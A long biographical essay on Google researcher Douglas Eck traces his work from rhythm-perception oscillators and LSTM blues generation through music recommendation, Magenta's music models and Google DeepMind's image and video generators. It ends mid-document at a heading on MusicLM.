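# Douglas Eck: a career from music cognition research to generative media at Google

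## Who is Douglas Eck, and what did he work on before Magenta?

Douglas Eck is a computer scientist and senior research director at Google, where he leads Google DeepMind's research on generative media, the company's term for generated images, video, 3D, music and audio. He also founded Magenta, a Google project on machine learning in art and music that began in 2016. Before Magenta, almost all his work concerned music, but only a small part of it involved making music.

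### From Albuquerque to Google

In the mid-1990s Eck wrote database code by day at a Department of Energy laboratory in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and played what he calls "punk-influenced bluegrass" by night. Cade Metz told the story in The New York Times in August 2017, in an article that Malaysia's New Straits Times reprinted. Eck told Metz that his "only goal in life" had been to mix AI and music. He enrolled at Indiana University in Bloomington, not far from where he grew up, and pitched that idea to Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and machines. Hofstadter turned him down, insisting that even the latest AI techniques were much too primitive.

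Eck stayed at Indiana anyway and completed a PhD in computer science and cognitive science in 2000. According to his official Google Research biography, *Douglas Eck*, he then went to Lugano, Switzerland, as a postdoctoral fellow with Jürgen Schmidhuber at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute. From 2003 to 2010 he taught computer science at the Université de Montréal, where he became an associate professor in the machine learning group that was later named Mila. He joined Google that year.

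### An oscillator that finds the beat

Eck's thesis, *Meter Through Synchrony* (2000), examined how people tap along to a rhythm. People who hear an unfamiliar rhythm soon start tapping a foot at regular intervals without noticing, and sometimes keep tapping through a silence. They have found the downbeat, a strong, regularly spaced beat, even if every note is equally loud and nothing in the sound marks it out. Eck modelled the foot-tapper as a relaxation oscillator, a system that builds up slowly and discharges quickly in a repeating cycle, as a firing neuron does.

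In his 2002 paper on the problem, *Finding Downbeats with a Relaxation Oscillator*, he used the FitzHugh-Nagumo oscillator, a simplified description of a nerve cell. A common textbook form has two equations:

dv/dt = v − v³/3 − w + I

dw/dt = ε(v + a − bw)

Here v is the cell's voltage, which can change fast, and w is its recovery, which changes slowly because ε is small. The constants a and b set the shape of the cycle. The input I is in this case the rhythm, with a pulse for every note. While v is low, w slowly falls until v can no longer stay low and jumps, which is the oscillator firing. Then w rises again, v drops back and the cycle restarts.

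The locking comes from the timing of the pulses. A pulse that arrives late in the slow phase, when the oscillator is nearly ready to fire, tips it over at once and so pulls the cycle into line with the note. The same pulse just after a firing does almost nothing. Take a 16-step pattern of the kind Eck used, with x for a note and a dot for silence:

x x x x x . . x x . x . x . . .

Suppose the oscillator's own cycle lasts about four steps. If it fires on steps 1, 5, 9 and 13, every firing coincides with a note. If the cycle starts one step later, only one firing in four does, and if it starts two or three steps later, half do. As the pattern repeats, the first alignment is the most stable, and it is probably also where a listener would tap.

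Eck ran the model on 35 patterns that the psychologists Dirk-Jan Povel and Peter Essens had devised for their work on rhythm perception, and its downbeats matched the expected ones in 34. The result is less impressive than it looks, because the expected downbeats came from another model, not from people tapping, and Eck excluded oscillators that failed to settle from the score.

An advantage of the oscillators was that Eck could connect them. In the thesis he coupled large numbers of them and showed that, with suitable connection strengths, they divide into groups that fire at stable offsets from one another. Such a network could still find downbeats when he gave it rhythms. He saw this as a step towards networks that could recreate a rhythm from memory, and he named a robotic arm that taps along as a long-term goal. Recreating a whole piece from memory required a different tool, which he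 found in Switzerland.

### A network that plays the blues

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a single number on. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

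A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and passes its internal state from each step to the next, so it retains information about what came before. If it can predict the next note of a melody, it can also generate a melody from a given opening by repeatedly adding the note it predicts and using that note as the next input.

Researchers had tried this in the 1990s, but the results lacked overall structure. Michael Mozer's 1994 CONCERT network, for instance, produced melodies that made sense from one note to the next but had little shape as a whole. The problem comes from how such networks are trained. To learn that bar 9 depends on something in bar 1, the training procedure has to carry the error back through every step in between, and each step multiplies the error signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, then after 96 steps the signal has shrunk to about 0.00004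 of its original size, too small for the network to learn from the distant event. If the factor is above 1, the signal grows out of control.

Schmidhuber and his student Sepp Hochreiter had published a remedy in 1997, which they called long short-term memory, or LSTM. It adds memory cells to the recurrent network, with gates that control what goes in and what comes out. Schmidhuber and two colleagues, Felix Gers and Fred Cummins, soon added a third gate, which controls how much of its old content a cell keeps. In simplified form, a cell in this extended version updates its content like this:

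new content = f × old content + i × new information

The network recomputes the gates f and i, which are numbers between 0 and 1, at every step. When f is 1 and i is 0, the cell keeps its current value, and the error signal passes back through it without shrinking. Even when f is 0.99, about 38% of the signal remains after 96 steps.

Hardly anyone was using LSTM at the time. Eck said in a podcast interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator (2017) that he, Gers and Alex Graves had felt like the only LSTM users in the world, three people in a room in Manno, a suburb of Lugano. He admitted that this was "a little bit reductionist".

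For their 2002 experiments, Eck and Schmidhuber chose the 12-bar blues, a form simple enough for a small network to learn but too long for older networks. They divided each bar into eight time steps, so a song had 96. Every note had its own input unit, either on or off. The chords were the same in every song. Eck wrote bar-long melodic phrases to fit each chord, and two choices for each of the twelve bars gave 2¹², or 4,096, possible training pieces.

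Eck and Schmidhuber first trained the network on the chords alone to test whether it could track its position in the form, and it could. They then added the melody, using separate cells for chords and melody. The chord cells sent information to the melody cells but received none back, so the melody could follow the harmony without disrupting it. After training, they gave the network an opening and had it continue from its own output. It produced new melodies over the chords, changed chords in the right places and repeated the form without drifting. They claimed it was the first neural network to compose music with global coherence, meaning that the piece held together as a whole and not just from one note to the next.

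The claim holds in a narrow sense. With one fixed chord sequence, the network had to learn only a single loop of 96 steps, which is closer to counting than to understanding harmony, and it was never given a song with a different form. Eck and Schmidhuber also didn't train an ordinary recurrent network on the same pieces, so the case that LSTM made the difference rests on other people's failures with other music and on the theory, which is good. The melodies are even harder to judge. A program that randomly chose one of Eck's two phrases for each bar would also have produced well-formed blues, so it's unclear how much the network added. Eck and Schmidhuber had no objective measure of the melodies' quality, though they reported that Eck, himself a jazz musician, liked them.

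Eck later told Y Combinator that the LSTM networks of those years had perhaps 50 to 100 hidden units, and that such models don't work well when both they and their training sets are small. He thought LSTM later became useful for speech and translation mostly because computers got faster and had more memory. His account makes Hofstadter's objection look reasonable. Graves kept working on LSTM through the years before it became useful, while Eck "more or less" stopped when he moved to Montréal.

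By 2017 Eck also doubted that plain LSTM would ever handle long musical structure. He said that a piece longer than five or ten seconds has repetitions and chord changes, and its notes have to follow from conditions that keep shifting. A recurrent network on its own, he said, was "not the whole answer". The blues experiments had avoided this difficulty by never changing the chord sequence.

### Describing a song from its sound

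In Montréal, Eck began working with recordings instead of notes on a grid, and his focus shifted from composing music to helping people find it. Most music recommenders then relied on collaborative filtering, which suggests what people with similar habits have listened to. This works well for popular artists but fails for new ones because nobody has listened to them yet, which engineers call the cold-start problem.

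In 2007 Eck, Paul Lamere and colleagues published *Automatic Generation of Social Tags for Music Recommendation*. They did the work at Sun Labs, the research arm of the computer company Sun Microsystems, where Lamere was a researcher. They started with the tags that listeners on the music site Last.fm attached to artists. Fans of The Shins, for example, had tagged the band "indie" 2,375 times, "mellow" 85 times and "Garden State", after a film, 39 times. Such tags describe a band in much more detail than a single genre does, but an unknown band has none. Eck and colleagues therefore set out to predict tags from the audio, and called the predicted tags autotags.

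Their program split up to a minute of each song into five-second pieces and reduced each piece to a few hundred numbers. Some described the sound's timbre and some the spread of its frequencies. The largest group captured rhythm by measuring how closely the sound resembled itself after a delay of between a quarter of a second and two seconds. For each tag, the program then classified the artist as having "none", "some" or "a lot" of it relative to other tags. An artist with 50 "rock" tags and no others had "a lot" of rock, while one with 5,000 "rock" tags and 10,000 "jazz" tags had only "some".

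Eck and colleagues made these decisions with AdaBoost, a method that builds one strong classifier out of many weak ones. Each weak classifier compared one number with a threshold and did hardly better than guessing. In each round, AdaBoost picks the weak classifier that does best on the training examples and adds its weighted vote to the total. For the tag "rock", the final votes on one piece of a song might be −3.56 for "none", 0.14 for "some" and 2.6 for "a lot". Eck and colleagues ignored the middle value and subtracted "none" from "a lot" to get the strength of the tag. Here that gives 2.6 − (−3.56) = 6.16, but they printed 7.16, an error that doesn't affect the results.

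The study was unusually large for its time, covering 89,924 songs by 1,277 artists and the 60 most popular tags. An earlier attempt to predict words from music, which Eck and colleagues cite for comparison, had used 255 songs. On songs held back from training, the program put the artist in the wrong one of the three classes 37.6% of the time on average, compared with about 67% for guessing. Error rates for individual tags ranged from 17.8% to 46.6%. The main result was that, for 100 artists whose music the program had not trained on, its top five autotags agreed with the listeners' top five tags 61.0% of the time, compared with 8.1% by chance.

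To test whether the autotags could also produce good recommendations, Eck and colleagues used them to list the artists most similar to a given artist, and compared the top 20 with a list drawn from Last.fm listening habits. The autotags matched 22.5% of that list, compared with 34.6% for the listeners' own tags and 3.9% for chance. The listeners' tags may have had an unfair advantage because they also came from Last.fm. Against a separate survey of about 1,000 listeners, the autotags scored 28.2% and the listeners' tags 29.7%, neither far above the 21.5% expected by chance.

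Combining autotags with listeners' tags worked better than using either alone, which is probably the most useful finding for anyone running a music service. Autotags could supplement listeners' tags and substitute for them where none existed. Eck and colleagues called the work preliminary and acknowledged that their evaluation favoured popular artists, which is unfortunate for a method meant to help obscure ones. They had also not yet tried autotags in a working recommender, which they described as the most important remaining test.

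### Music recommendation at Google

At Google, Eck worked on Instant Mix, which built a playlist around any song the user picked. It launched in May 2011 with Music Beta, a service that let people store their music collections online. Eck (2011), in *Instant Mix for Music Beta by Google*, explained the method in terms similar to those of the autotagging paper. Software analysed the audio to answer questions such as "Is it angry?" and "Can I jog to it?", and learning algorithms combined the answers with information about artists from the web. A mellow U2 song would lead to a mellower playlist than an energetic one from the same album. An unknown Bob Dylan cover band could appear alongside Dylan if it sounded like him.

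Google's Instant Mix did badly in its first outside test. Lamere, Eck's co-author from Sun, ran the test and published the results on his blog, Music Machinery, in *How good is Google's Instant Mix?* (2011), where he disclosed that he now worked for The Echo Nest, which had a rival playlist engine. He loaded about 7,800 of his own tracks into three systems, requested five 25-song playlists from each, and counted the songs that plainly did not belong. Instant Mix had 62, about half of its selections. Its Miles Davis playlist included Coldplay, and one that began with 1960s progressive rock ended with an hour-long panel discussion about internet radio. Apple's iTunes Genius scored 12, including a penalty of ten for failing to produce a Beatles playlist, and The Echo Nest scored zero.

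Lamere's test relied on a small sample, his own taste and record collection, and he had a stake in the outcome. But a panel discussion was clearly out of place in a music playlist. Ten days later he repeated the test and reported in Music Machinery's *Google Instant Mix and iTunes Genius fix their WTFs* (2011) that the glaring errors were gone. He did not fully clear Google, because it had studied his collection in the meantime, with his permission. His test therefore could not show whether the fix helped anyone else.

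Eck stayed with the subject for several more years. The abstract of his 2012 talk, *Machine Learning Methods for Music Discovery and Recommendation*, links Google's recommendation work directly to autotagging and describes planned demonstrations of what audio analysis can and cannot achieve. By the time of his Montréal lecture, *Music recommendation and discovery at scale* (2014), he was leading a team on music recommendation, search and discovery. He was still using audio to reach little-known music, now alongside collaborative filtering and Google's database of facts about artists. The lecture's central question was what listeners want from a streaming service, and he said he had no complete answer. When he was about to launch Magenta, The Next Web's *Google wants to teach computers to create art from scratch* (2016) introduced him as the researcher behind Google Play Music's recommendations.

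He returned to the question a decade later in *From prompting to directing*, a 2026 interview with Google's marketing publication, Think with Google. He said collaborative filtering had "worked incredibly well" for YouTube, but AI could now do much better. He compared the better approach to a good sommelier, who doesn't ask for "your last 500 wine purchases" but works out what the customer wants at that moment. Eck was talking about advertising, and he was offering an analogy rather than describing a tested system. He and his colleagues had made the same complaint in 2007, when they objected that collaborative filtering takes little account of whether someone wants an album for dinner, jogging or work.

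## What did Magenta set out to do, and what did it produce?

Eck created Magenta in 2015, according to *An overview of Generative AI*, a summer-course lecture he gave in August 2023 that appeared online as Eck (2024). The project existed inside Google Brain, Google's deep learning research team, before anyone outside knew about it. Eck previewed it in May 2016 at Moogfest, a music and technology festival in Durham, North Carolina, and Google launched it publicly on 1 June. *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation* (Briot, Hadjeres and Pachet, 2017) uses the public launch as the starting date and gives June 2016.

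### Two goals and four problems

In the launch post on Magenta's blog, Eck asked whether machine learning could create compelling art and music and, if not, why not. He set the project a research goal of developing algorithms that learn to generate art and music, "potentially creating compelling and artistic content on their own". He also set a social goal of building a community of artists, programmers and machine learning researchers around free, open-source tools.

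He also listed four research problems:

- **Generation:** how to build networks that produce something new, and how to use people's feedback to improve them.
- **Attention and surprise:** artists direct an audience to one thing at the expense of another and change over time, which a program that only samples from learned patterns does not do.
- **Storytelling:** how to combine all this into a long narrative arc, which Eck thought was perhaps the biggest challenge.
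- **Evaluation:** how to tell which of 20 music generators is any good, when a model can predict its training data well and still produce music that nobody likes.

On storytelling, Eck wrote that much machine-generated music was good in small chunks but had no long-term arc, and that "my own 2002 music generation work falls into this category". He and Schmidhuber had claimed global coherence for that work, but keeping its place in a 12-bar loop did not give the music a narrative arc. By admitting this, he gave up most of what made the claim impressive. In the 2023 lecture, he described the aim of the early work more modestly, as building "stable pattern generators", and said the music "didn't stand the test of time".

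Magenta covered art in general, but most of its early work was on music. In MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's AI Can Write Beautiful Songs* (2017), Eck called this "just a bias of mine", since he had spent his whole career on music and audio. He hoped that progress on something as complicated as music would carry over to other fields. In the lecture he added that music and art are "relatively user safe compared to dialogue", and that mistakes in music are fairly easy to detect. That is true of a wrong chord but not of a dull piece, which turned out to be the harder problem.

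### A test melody and blended sounds

Magenta's first published melody came from a small LSTM that continued a four-note prompt. Eck later called it "almost like a test file", something to get the code working, and said that not much had happened in the field since his 2002 experiments. The response pleased him. Within two weeks, strangers had found the melody online and recorded themselves playing along, without telling the Magenta team. One of them got the chords wrong and added a bridge.

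NSynth, from 2017, dealt with the sound of single notes instead of melodies. Engel, Resnick and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Audio Synthesis of Musical Notes with WaveNet Autoencoders*, built it on WaveNet, a network from DeepMind that generates audio one sample at a time, each predicted from the samples before it. On its own, WaveNet produces realistic sound that soon turns into babble. Engel and colleagues therefore added an encoder, a second network that compresses a recording into a short code, and had WaveNet rebuild the sound with that code as a guide:

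p(x) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, f(x))

Here x is the recording, xᵢ is one of its samples and f(x) is the code. A four-second note has 64,000 samples. Its code has 2,000 numbers, 16 for each of 125 time steps, so the encoder has to keep only what matters about the note.

The codes make it possible to blend instruments. If you average the codes for a flute and an organ and let WaveNet turn the result into audio, you get a single note with some of the character of both. Averaging the recordings instead gives the sound of a flute and an organ playing together.

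Engel and colleagues trained NSynth on 306,043 notes from 1,006 instruments and released the dataset. To test the system, they trained a separate classifier to identify a note's pitch. It was right for 91.6% of original recordings, 79.6% of NSynth's reconstructions and 46.9% of those from a simpler system. The test measured how much of a note survives compression, but not whether the blends were musically useful.

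Magenta also produced Sketch-RNN, a drawing network developed mainly by the researcher David Ha. It learned from millions of quick sketches that people had made in an online guessing game. The network was too small to memorise them, so it had to learn what drawings of the same thing, such as a cat, have in common. An extra training rule kept the codes it used to represent drawings spread out in a bell-shaped distribution, so that even a random code would decode into a plausible picture. Eck told Software Engineering Daily (2018), a programming podcast, that the network drew a huge variety of yoga poses only when this rule was on.

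### Writing a performance as a list of events

Magenta trained its piano models on recorded performances. A score lists the notes, but a pianist also varies the speed and loudness, and without this variation even good music sounds mechanical. MIDI, a format that electronic instruments have used since 1983, records which keys a player presses, when and how hard, but not the sound. *This Time with Feeling* (Oore, Simon and colleagues, 2018) used about 1,400 MIDI recordings of skilled pianists at the International Piano-e-Competition, where contestants played Disklaviers, real pianos with sensors inside.

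Their model, Performance RNN, was an LSTM that treated a performance as a list of events, much as a language model treats text as a list of words. Eck credits the idea mainly to his colleague Ian Simon. There are 413 possible events: 128 that start a note, 128 that stop one, 125 that move the clock forward by between 8 milliseconds and one second, and 32 that set the loudness of the notes that follow. Middle C, which is note 60 in MIDI, held for 2.4 seconds, looks like this:

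1. Set loudness to level 20
2. Start note 60
3. Move the clock forward 1 second
4. Move the clock forward 1 second
5. Move the clock forward 0.4 seconds
6. Stop note 60

On a grid with a column for every 8 milliseconds, the same note would fill 300 columns. For a chord, the list contains several note starts before the clock next advances. This keeps the list short where little happens, and it is still precise enough for expressive timing because listeners generally can't detect a shift of less than about 10 milliseconds.

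Oore and colleagues measured how well the network predicted the next event in performances it had not trained on, but they warned that such scores can mislead. The version with the best score ignored loudness, so it had less to predict. They relied more on informal comments from musicians. Several praised the phrasing, and some asked whether a person had played, even though they had been told that a computer made the clips. One composer heard a clip move from Mozart to William Walton to Scott Joplin, and a piano teacher heard "a very drunken Chopin". Oore and colleagues largely agreed, comparing the system to a pianist who plays very well but hasn't worked out what to play and can't quite remember what came before.

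Eck didn't dispute this criticism. MIT Technology Review called the music "meandering" in 2017, and he answered that nothing in the model decided where a piece should go. A year later he told Software Engineering Daily that such a model would "just wander away, making quasi-realistic piano music for you", which was "not that interesting long-term".

### How a transformer repeats a phrase

An LSTM has to compress everything it may use later into a memory of fixed size. A transformer, the kind of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, can refer directly to any earlier part of the sequence through a mechanism called attention. For each new event, the network computes a list of numbers called a query, q, and compares it with a similar list, the key kⱼ, for every earlier event j. The better the query and key match, the more weight event j gets in the next prediction.

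The original transformer handled position awkwardly for music, where the distance between two notes usually matters more than where they fall in the piece. Huang, Vaswani and colleagues (2018), in *Music Transformer*, used a version of attention with an added term for distance:

weight on event j ∝ exp((q · kⱼ + q · eᵣ) / √d)

Here r is the number of events between the two positions, eᵣ is a list of numbers that the network learns for that distance, and d is the length of the lists. Suppose two earlier notes match the query equally well. Without the distance term, each gets half the weight. If the term raises one note's scaled score by 2, perhaps because that note lies exactly one phrase back, its share rises to 88%.

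This makes repetition easy, since the network can give most of its weight to the same point in the previous phrase and predict something similar. It can also vary the phrase, because the prediction depends on the more recent notes too. In his lecture Eck showed a visualisation in which coloured arcs connect each new note to the earlier notes with the most weight. When a refrain returns, the arcs connect it to its previous appearance.

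Two of the co-authors, Ashish Vaswani and Jakob Uszkoreit, had already introduced the distance term in a paper with Peter Shaw, but their version took too much memory for long pieces. For a sequence of 2,048 events, Huang and colleagues cut the memory needed per layer from 8.5 gigabytes to 4.2 megabytes. They noticed that a much smaller table held all the products they needed, but in the wrong places, so they shifted its rows instead of building a larger one. Music Transformer could then generate about 60 seconds of coherent piano music, compared with about 15 for earlier LSTMs. When they gave it the opening of a Chopin étude, it developed the motif into phrases that it repeated and varied, while the LSTM soon drifted to other material.

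The listening test was much weaker evidence of long-term structure. In 180 comparisons, participants heard pairs of continuations and said which was more musical. Music Transformer beat an ordinary transformer, which lacked the distance term, by 23 to 6 with one tie. It beat the LSTM by only 18 to 11, also with one tie, which could have been chance. The excerpts lasted 10 to 15 seconds because the ordinary transformer's output deteriorated beyond that, so the test largely left out long-term structure, which Huang and colleagues most wanted to show. The test also showed no significant difference between Music Transformer and human performances, but they attributed this to the short clips and wrote that real music was "definitely still better".

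The test supported Eck's 2016 warning about evaluation. The ordinary transformer predicted unseen performances better than the LSTM, but across all the comparisons listeners rated the LSTM's music significantly higher.

### MAESTRO

Performance RNN and Music Transformer produced only lists of notes, which a separate piano synthesiser had to play. In *Enabling Factorized Piano Music Modeling and Generation with the MAESTRO Dataset*, Hawthorne, Stasyuk and colleagues (2018) aimed to learn from recordings and generate new ones. They needed precisely matched audio and MIDI of the same performances. The piano competition had both, but its organisers had recorded them separately, with different start times and small drifts. Hawthorne and colleagues synthesised piano audio from the MIDI, shifted it to line up with the real recording, and then stretched or compressed it slightly to correct the remaining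 differences. The resulting dataset contains 172 hours of piano music, about ten times as much as any comparable dataset, with notes and audio aligned to within about 3 milliseconds.

The researchers used this dataset to train a chain of three networks. One transcribes recordings into notes, Music Transformer learns from the transcriptions and composes new notes, and a WaveNet turns those notes into sound. They reasoned that no single network could yet handle both the shape of a sound wave and the structure of a piece, so they divided the work much as it is divided between composers and instruments. Once the transcriber is trained, the other two networks can learn from piano recordings that have no MIDI.

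The transcriber scored 95.3% for finding the right notes at the right time on recordings from the dataset that it had not trained on. This score combines the share of its notes that were correct with the share of the real notes that it found. It fell to 77.5% when each note's ending and loudness also had to be right. To test the sound, Hawthorne and colleagues played listeners pairs of 20-second clips, asked which was more like a recording of someone playing a real piano, and collected 640 ratings. Listeners didn't significantly prefer real recordings to WaveNet's versions of human performances, which reproduced the players' breathing and the audience shifting in their seats. The team did not report the same success for clips whose notes Music Transformer had composed, so the test is evidence that the synthesiser came close to the sound of a real piano, but not that the composing came close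 to a human composer's.

Eck co-wrote all four papers but was not the lead author of any. He is fifth of seven authors on NSynth, fourth of five on Performance RNN, and last on Music Transformer and MAESTRO, the position that usually goes to a senior researcher in this field. He founded the project, chose its direction and ran the team, but he was not the inventor of these models. In interviews he generally credits particular ideas to the colleagues who had them, and he says he only "helped out a little bit" on Sketch-RNN.

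### Musicians and their tools

Eck, a musician himself, had assumed he understood what musicians wanted. "It turns out, I didn't," he told Software Engineering Daily. The team spent a year on software that users had to install with programmers' tools, expecting musicians to leave their usual programs for a coding environment. But musicians would not give up Ableton Live, a popular program for producing and performing music.

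Magenta changed course and released Magenta.js, which runs its models in a web browser. Programmers began to build smart drum machines and other musical toys with it. In 2019, Magenta released Magenta Studio, a set of plug-ins for Ableton Live. According to the abstract on Eck's Google Research profile, the project aimed to bring such systems to professional musicians and focused on easy installation. Another Google group, in London, put NSynth into a box called NSynth Super, which lets players blend sounds by moving a finger across a grid. Eck was shocked by how much people loved having a physical object to play. In an earlier talk, which Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Doug Eck on creativity* paraphrases, he had called guitar pedals the perfect interface because they are clear and indestructible.

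He also came to care more about giving artists control than about improving the output. During training, for example, Simon and Oore gave the piano network a running count of the notes it was playing. A user could later change that number to get sparser or busier music. Eck argued that an artist who controls the result can call it her own.

There is little independent evidence of how well the tools work. In *Workflow-Based Evaluation of Music Generation Systems* (2025), Dadman, Bremdal and Bergsland tried eight open-source systems in music production, including Magenta Studio and DDSP-VST, a Magenta plug-in for shaping the character of a sound. They found the systems useful as a complement to a producer's skills but weak at sustaining a theme or structure. These findings cover the whole group and come from a single evaluator, so they are weak evidence about Magenta in particular. They do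 match what the musicians had told Oore and colleagues years earlier.

### The electric guitar

Eck's favourite comparison for Magenta's work is the electric guitar. In the launch post he wrote that the guitar makers Rickenbacker and Gibson surely didn't have Jimi Hendrix or St. Vincent in mind. Magenta would likewise build the instrument without knowing what artists would do with it. At the end of his 2023 lecture, he said that an engineer who designs a guitar amplifier tries to stop it distorting, and then a guitarist turns it up until it does. He then quoted a passage by the musician and producer Brian Eno, who argues that whatever people find "weird, ugly, uncomfortable, and nasty" about a new medium will become its signature. Eno's examples include the jitter of digital video and the distorted guitar, the sound of something too loud for its medium. Eck said the passage captured what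 he wanted from Magenta, and that this was why engineers had to work with artists.

The guitar comparison suits NSynth well, since a player still has to choose every note, but it suits Performance RNN much less. A guitar doesn't write the tune, and the player can turn its distortion up or down, whereas a user of the early piano models could do little when the music wandered except stop it. Eck's growing interest in control looks like an attempt to give users more say over the music.

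### Real-time models, and the launch goals ten years on

Magenta's recent releases are closer to instruments. In June 2025, Adam Roberts, a longtime member of the team, announced Magenta RealTime in *Introducing Magenta RealTime* (Roberts, 2025). The model generates a continuous stream of music that the player steers with text or audio, for instance by gradually mixing one style into another. It is the open relative of Google's Lyria RealTime model, and anyone can download its trained weights. Magenta called it "a return of open releases", which implies there had been a break.

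The model generates music in two-second chunks, each based on the chosen style and only the previous ten seconds of music. On free online hardware, each chunk took 1.25 seconds to generate, fast enough to keep the music going. A change of style took two seconds or more to be heard, and Magenta acknowledged that the model could not create longer song structures by itself. *Live Music Models*, the accompanying paper (Caillon, McWilliams and colleagues, 2025), reported that the model beat other open models on automatic measures of music quality. Eck is 28th of the paper's 34 authors.

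Magenta RealTime 2 followed in June 2026. It works in steps of 40 milliseconds and, according to Magenta, responds in about 200 milliseconds, compared with about three seconds for the previous version. It runs on a recent MacBook and accepts MIDI, so a musician can play it from a keyboard, either setting the exact timing of each note or holding down a chord and leaving its timing to the model. The delay is still two-fifths of a beat at 120 beats per minute. The team found it too slow for playing drums, and the only control players have over the drums is to switch them off.

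Magenta's releases are only partly open. Google DeepMind's *Model Card for Magenta RealTime 2* (2026) lists permissive licences for both the code and the weights, but less is public about the training data. Magenta described the first model's data as about 190,000 hours of mostly instrumental stock music from several sources, and OSAI Index's *Magenta*, an entry in a public register of how open AI systems are, found no details beyond the weights.

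Magenta has largely met its community goal when it comes to supplying tools. Its code, datasets and models are free to use, and the latest model runs on hardware that many musicians own. It is much less clear how many of them use it in finished work.

The record on the research goal is more mixed. Generation improved enormously, and there was some progress on feedback. In one study listed on Eck's Google Research profile, researchers trained Sketch-RNN on the facial expressions of a small group of viewers, and other people rated its drawings more highly afterward. Surprise was harder to achieve, and an early attempt to generate puns produced no jokes because, Eck told MIT Technology Review, the training never settled on a solution. On storytelling, Music Transformer produced a minute of piano music with recurring phrases, but the design of the first RealTime model favored immediate response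 over long structure and left the player to shape the overall piece.

When Magenta announced the 2026 model, it wrote that for a decade it had championed AI as "a tool for musicians, never a replacement". That may well be the better division of labour, but it is not quite the original plan. In 2016 Eck wanted tools for artists, but he also hoped for algorithms that might make compelling art on their own.

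## What does Eck direct at Google DeepMind?

Eck now mainly directs research that other people do. His work went beyond music even in the Magenta years. According to an early biography from the arts organisation Gray Area, he worked on programs that summarise and write text, and on ways to improve generated content with users' feedback. He became a research director on the Brain team, which Google merged in April 2023 with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, to form Google DeepMind.

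### From one project to many

He has held his present title since at least May 2024, when Google used it to list him as a speaker at I/O, its annual developer conference. His Google Research profile still gave that title in October 2026. According to the profile, he leads generative media and a broader group that works on language, computer vision, basic learning algorithms and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The profile describes his own research as between machine learning and human-computer interaction.

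Eck shares leadership of Google DeepMind's generative media group with others. The creativity podcast Syncreate introduced him as the group's research co-lead, and AI Engineer's conference profile *Dumitru Erhan* lists Erhan, another senior research director, as co-lead of Gemini Omni, the group's newest model.

Eck's publications cover many of these areas. They include a 2022 study of repeated text in language models' training data, which found one passage with more than 200,000 near-copies in a single dataset. The best known is the 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights that Google trained on 6,144 of its own chips. PaLM outscored the average person on BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks. Eck shares authorship of the paper with more than forty other people, so his being listed indicates little about what he did.

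In an August 2023 lecture, Eck said of Imagen, Google's 2022 image generator, "This work reported up to me, but I didn't do this research." When he explained how the team had trained it, he asked anyone who knew better to correct him. Part of his job was finding computing time. He said artists who wanted more didn't always get it while Google was training the models behind its chatbot Bard.

### Imagen: a picture out of noise

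The lecture is still a good guide to how these systems work. One prompt Eck read out, "a blue balloon stuck in the branches of a redwood tree", was for a video but works equally well for an image.

Imagen is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image in many small steps. In training, a program takes a real picture and mixes noise into every pixel:

noisy pixel = √a × original pixel + √(1 − a) × noise

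When a is 1 the picture is clean, and when a is close to 0 only noise is left. The network takes the noisy picture and the value of a and predicts the noise. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and a = 0.25. The noisy pixel is then about 0.05. If the network predicts the noise exactly, rearranging the formula gives 0.8 back. If it predicts −0.3, the result is 0.63. The same error matters more when there is more noise, and at a = 0.01 it would put the result off by about 1, which is more than the pixel's original brightness. The program therefore removes only a little of the predicted noise at a time and then runs the network again.

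To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. Eck called diffusion an invertible process, which is a little loose, because the noise destroys the original picture and running the steps backwards from fresh noise produces a new one.

A language model turns the words of the prompt into lists of numbers, which the image network receives along with the noise. At each step, the network therefore predicts what to remove given that the picture should show a balloon in a redwood. The Imagen team kept the language model frozen, meaning they did not train it further. Eck attributed this to expediency, since existing models worked fine.

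Imagen first makes a small picture and then enlarges it in stages with further diffusion models, up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. If the first picture is 64 by 64, the last has 256 times as many pixels, so the later stages must generate nearly all the fine detail, such as a tree's bark and needles. These stages also receive the prompt, which keeps an object such as a balloon from changing into something else as the picture is enlarged.

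### Parti and Phenaki: pictures and video as tokens

Parti, another Google system from 2022, uses a different method to produce a similar picture from the same prompt. It treats the picture as a sequence of tokens, the units that a language model predicts. Cutting an image into a grid of 32 by 32 patches and replacing each patch with the closest entry in a learned catalogue gives a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A transformer predicts the image tokens one at a time, based on the prompt and the tokens predicted so far. A decoder then turns the tokens into pixels, and a final step sharpens the image.

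Eck liked the Parti team's comparison of four versions of the model, with 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. All four had the same design, but the larger versions were better at spelling the words "welcome friends" in a picture.

Eck used Parti to argue that much of what large language models do is translation, if images count as a language. His other example was robots. In a Google project called SayCan, a language model broke a request for a fresh Coke into steps such as going to the refrigerator and opening the door, and other software worked out the movements. In its successor, RT-2, the model itself produced the movements as tokens. Eck thought chatbots gave a more misleading picture of language models than these examples did, because people credit a program that talks to them with more agency than it probably has.

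Video models also have to keep details consistent as the picture changes, so that a green dress doesn't turn purple between frames. Imagen Video extended Imagen's diffusion to a third dimension, time, while Phenaki turned video into tokens. The balloon prompt opened a Phenaki film in which the camera moves to a zoo, a giraffe picks the balloon from a branch, and the balloon floats away. Each event had its own prompt, and the model carried the scene over from one prompt to the next.

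An audience member asked whether the demonstrations were cherry-picked. "This is worse than cherry-picked," Eck answered. Irina Blok, the designer who drew the Android robot, had stayed up for hours chaining prompts to make the film. Her film shows what a skilled person can make with Phenaki, and Eck did not claim that it showed more.

Some of his other claims for the system are harder to accept. He said it ran about a hundred times faster than diffusion models, partly because it relied on a frozen language model, but by his own account Imagen, which is a diffusion model, relied on one too. He also said there was no real limit on how long such a video could be, but Magenta's piano models could also play for as long as anyone liked, and their music wandered.

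### MusicLM: music from a description

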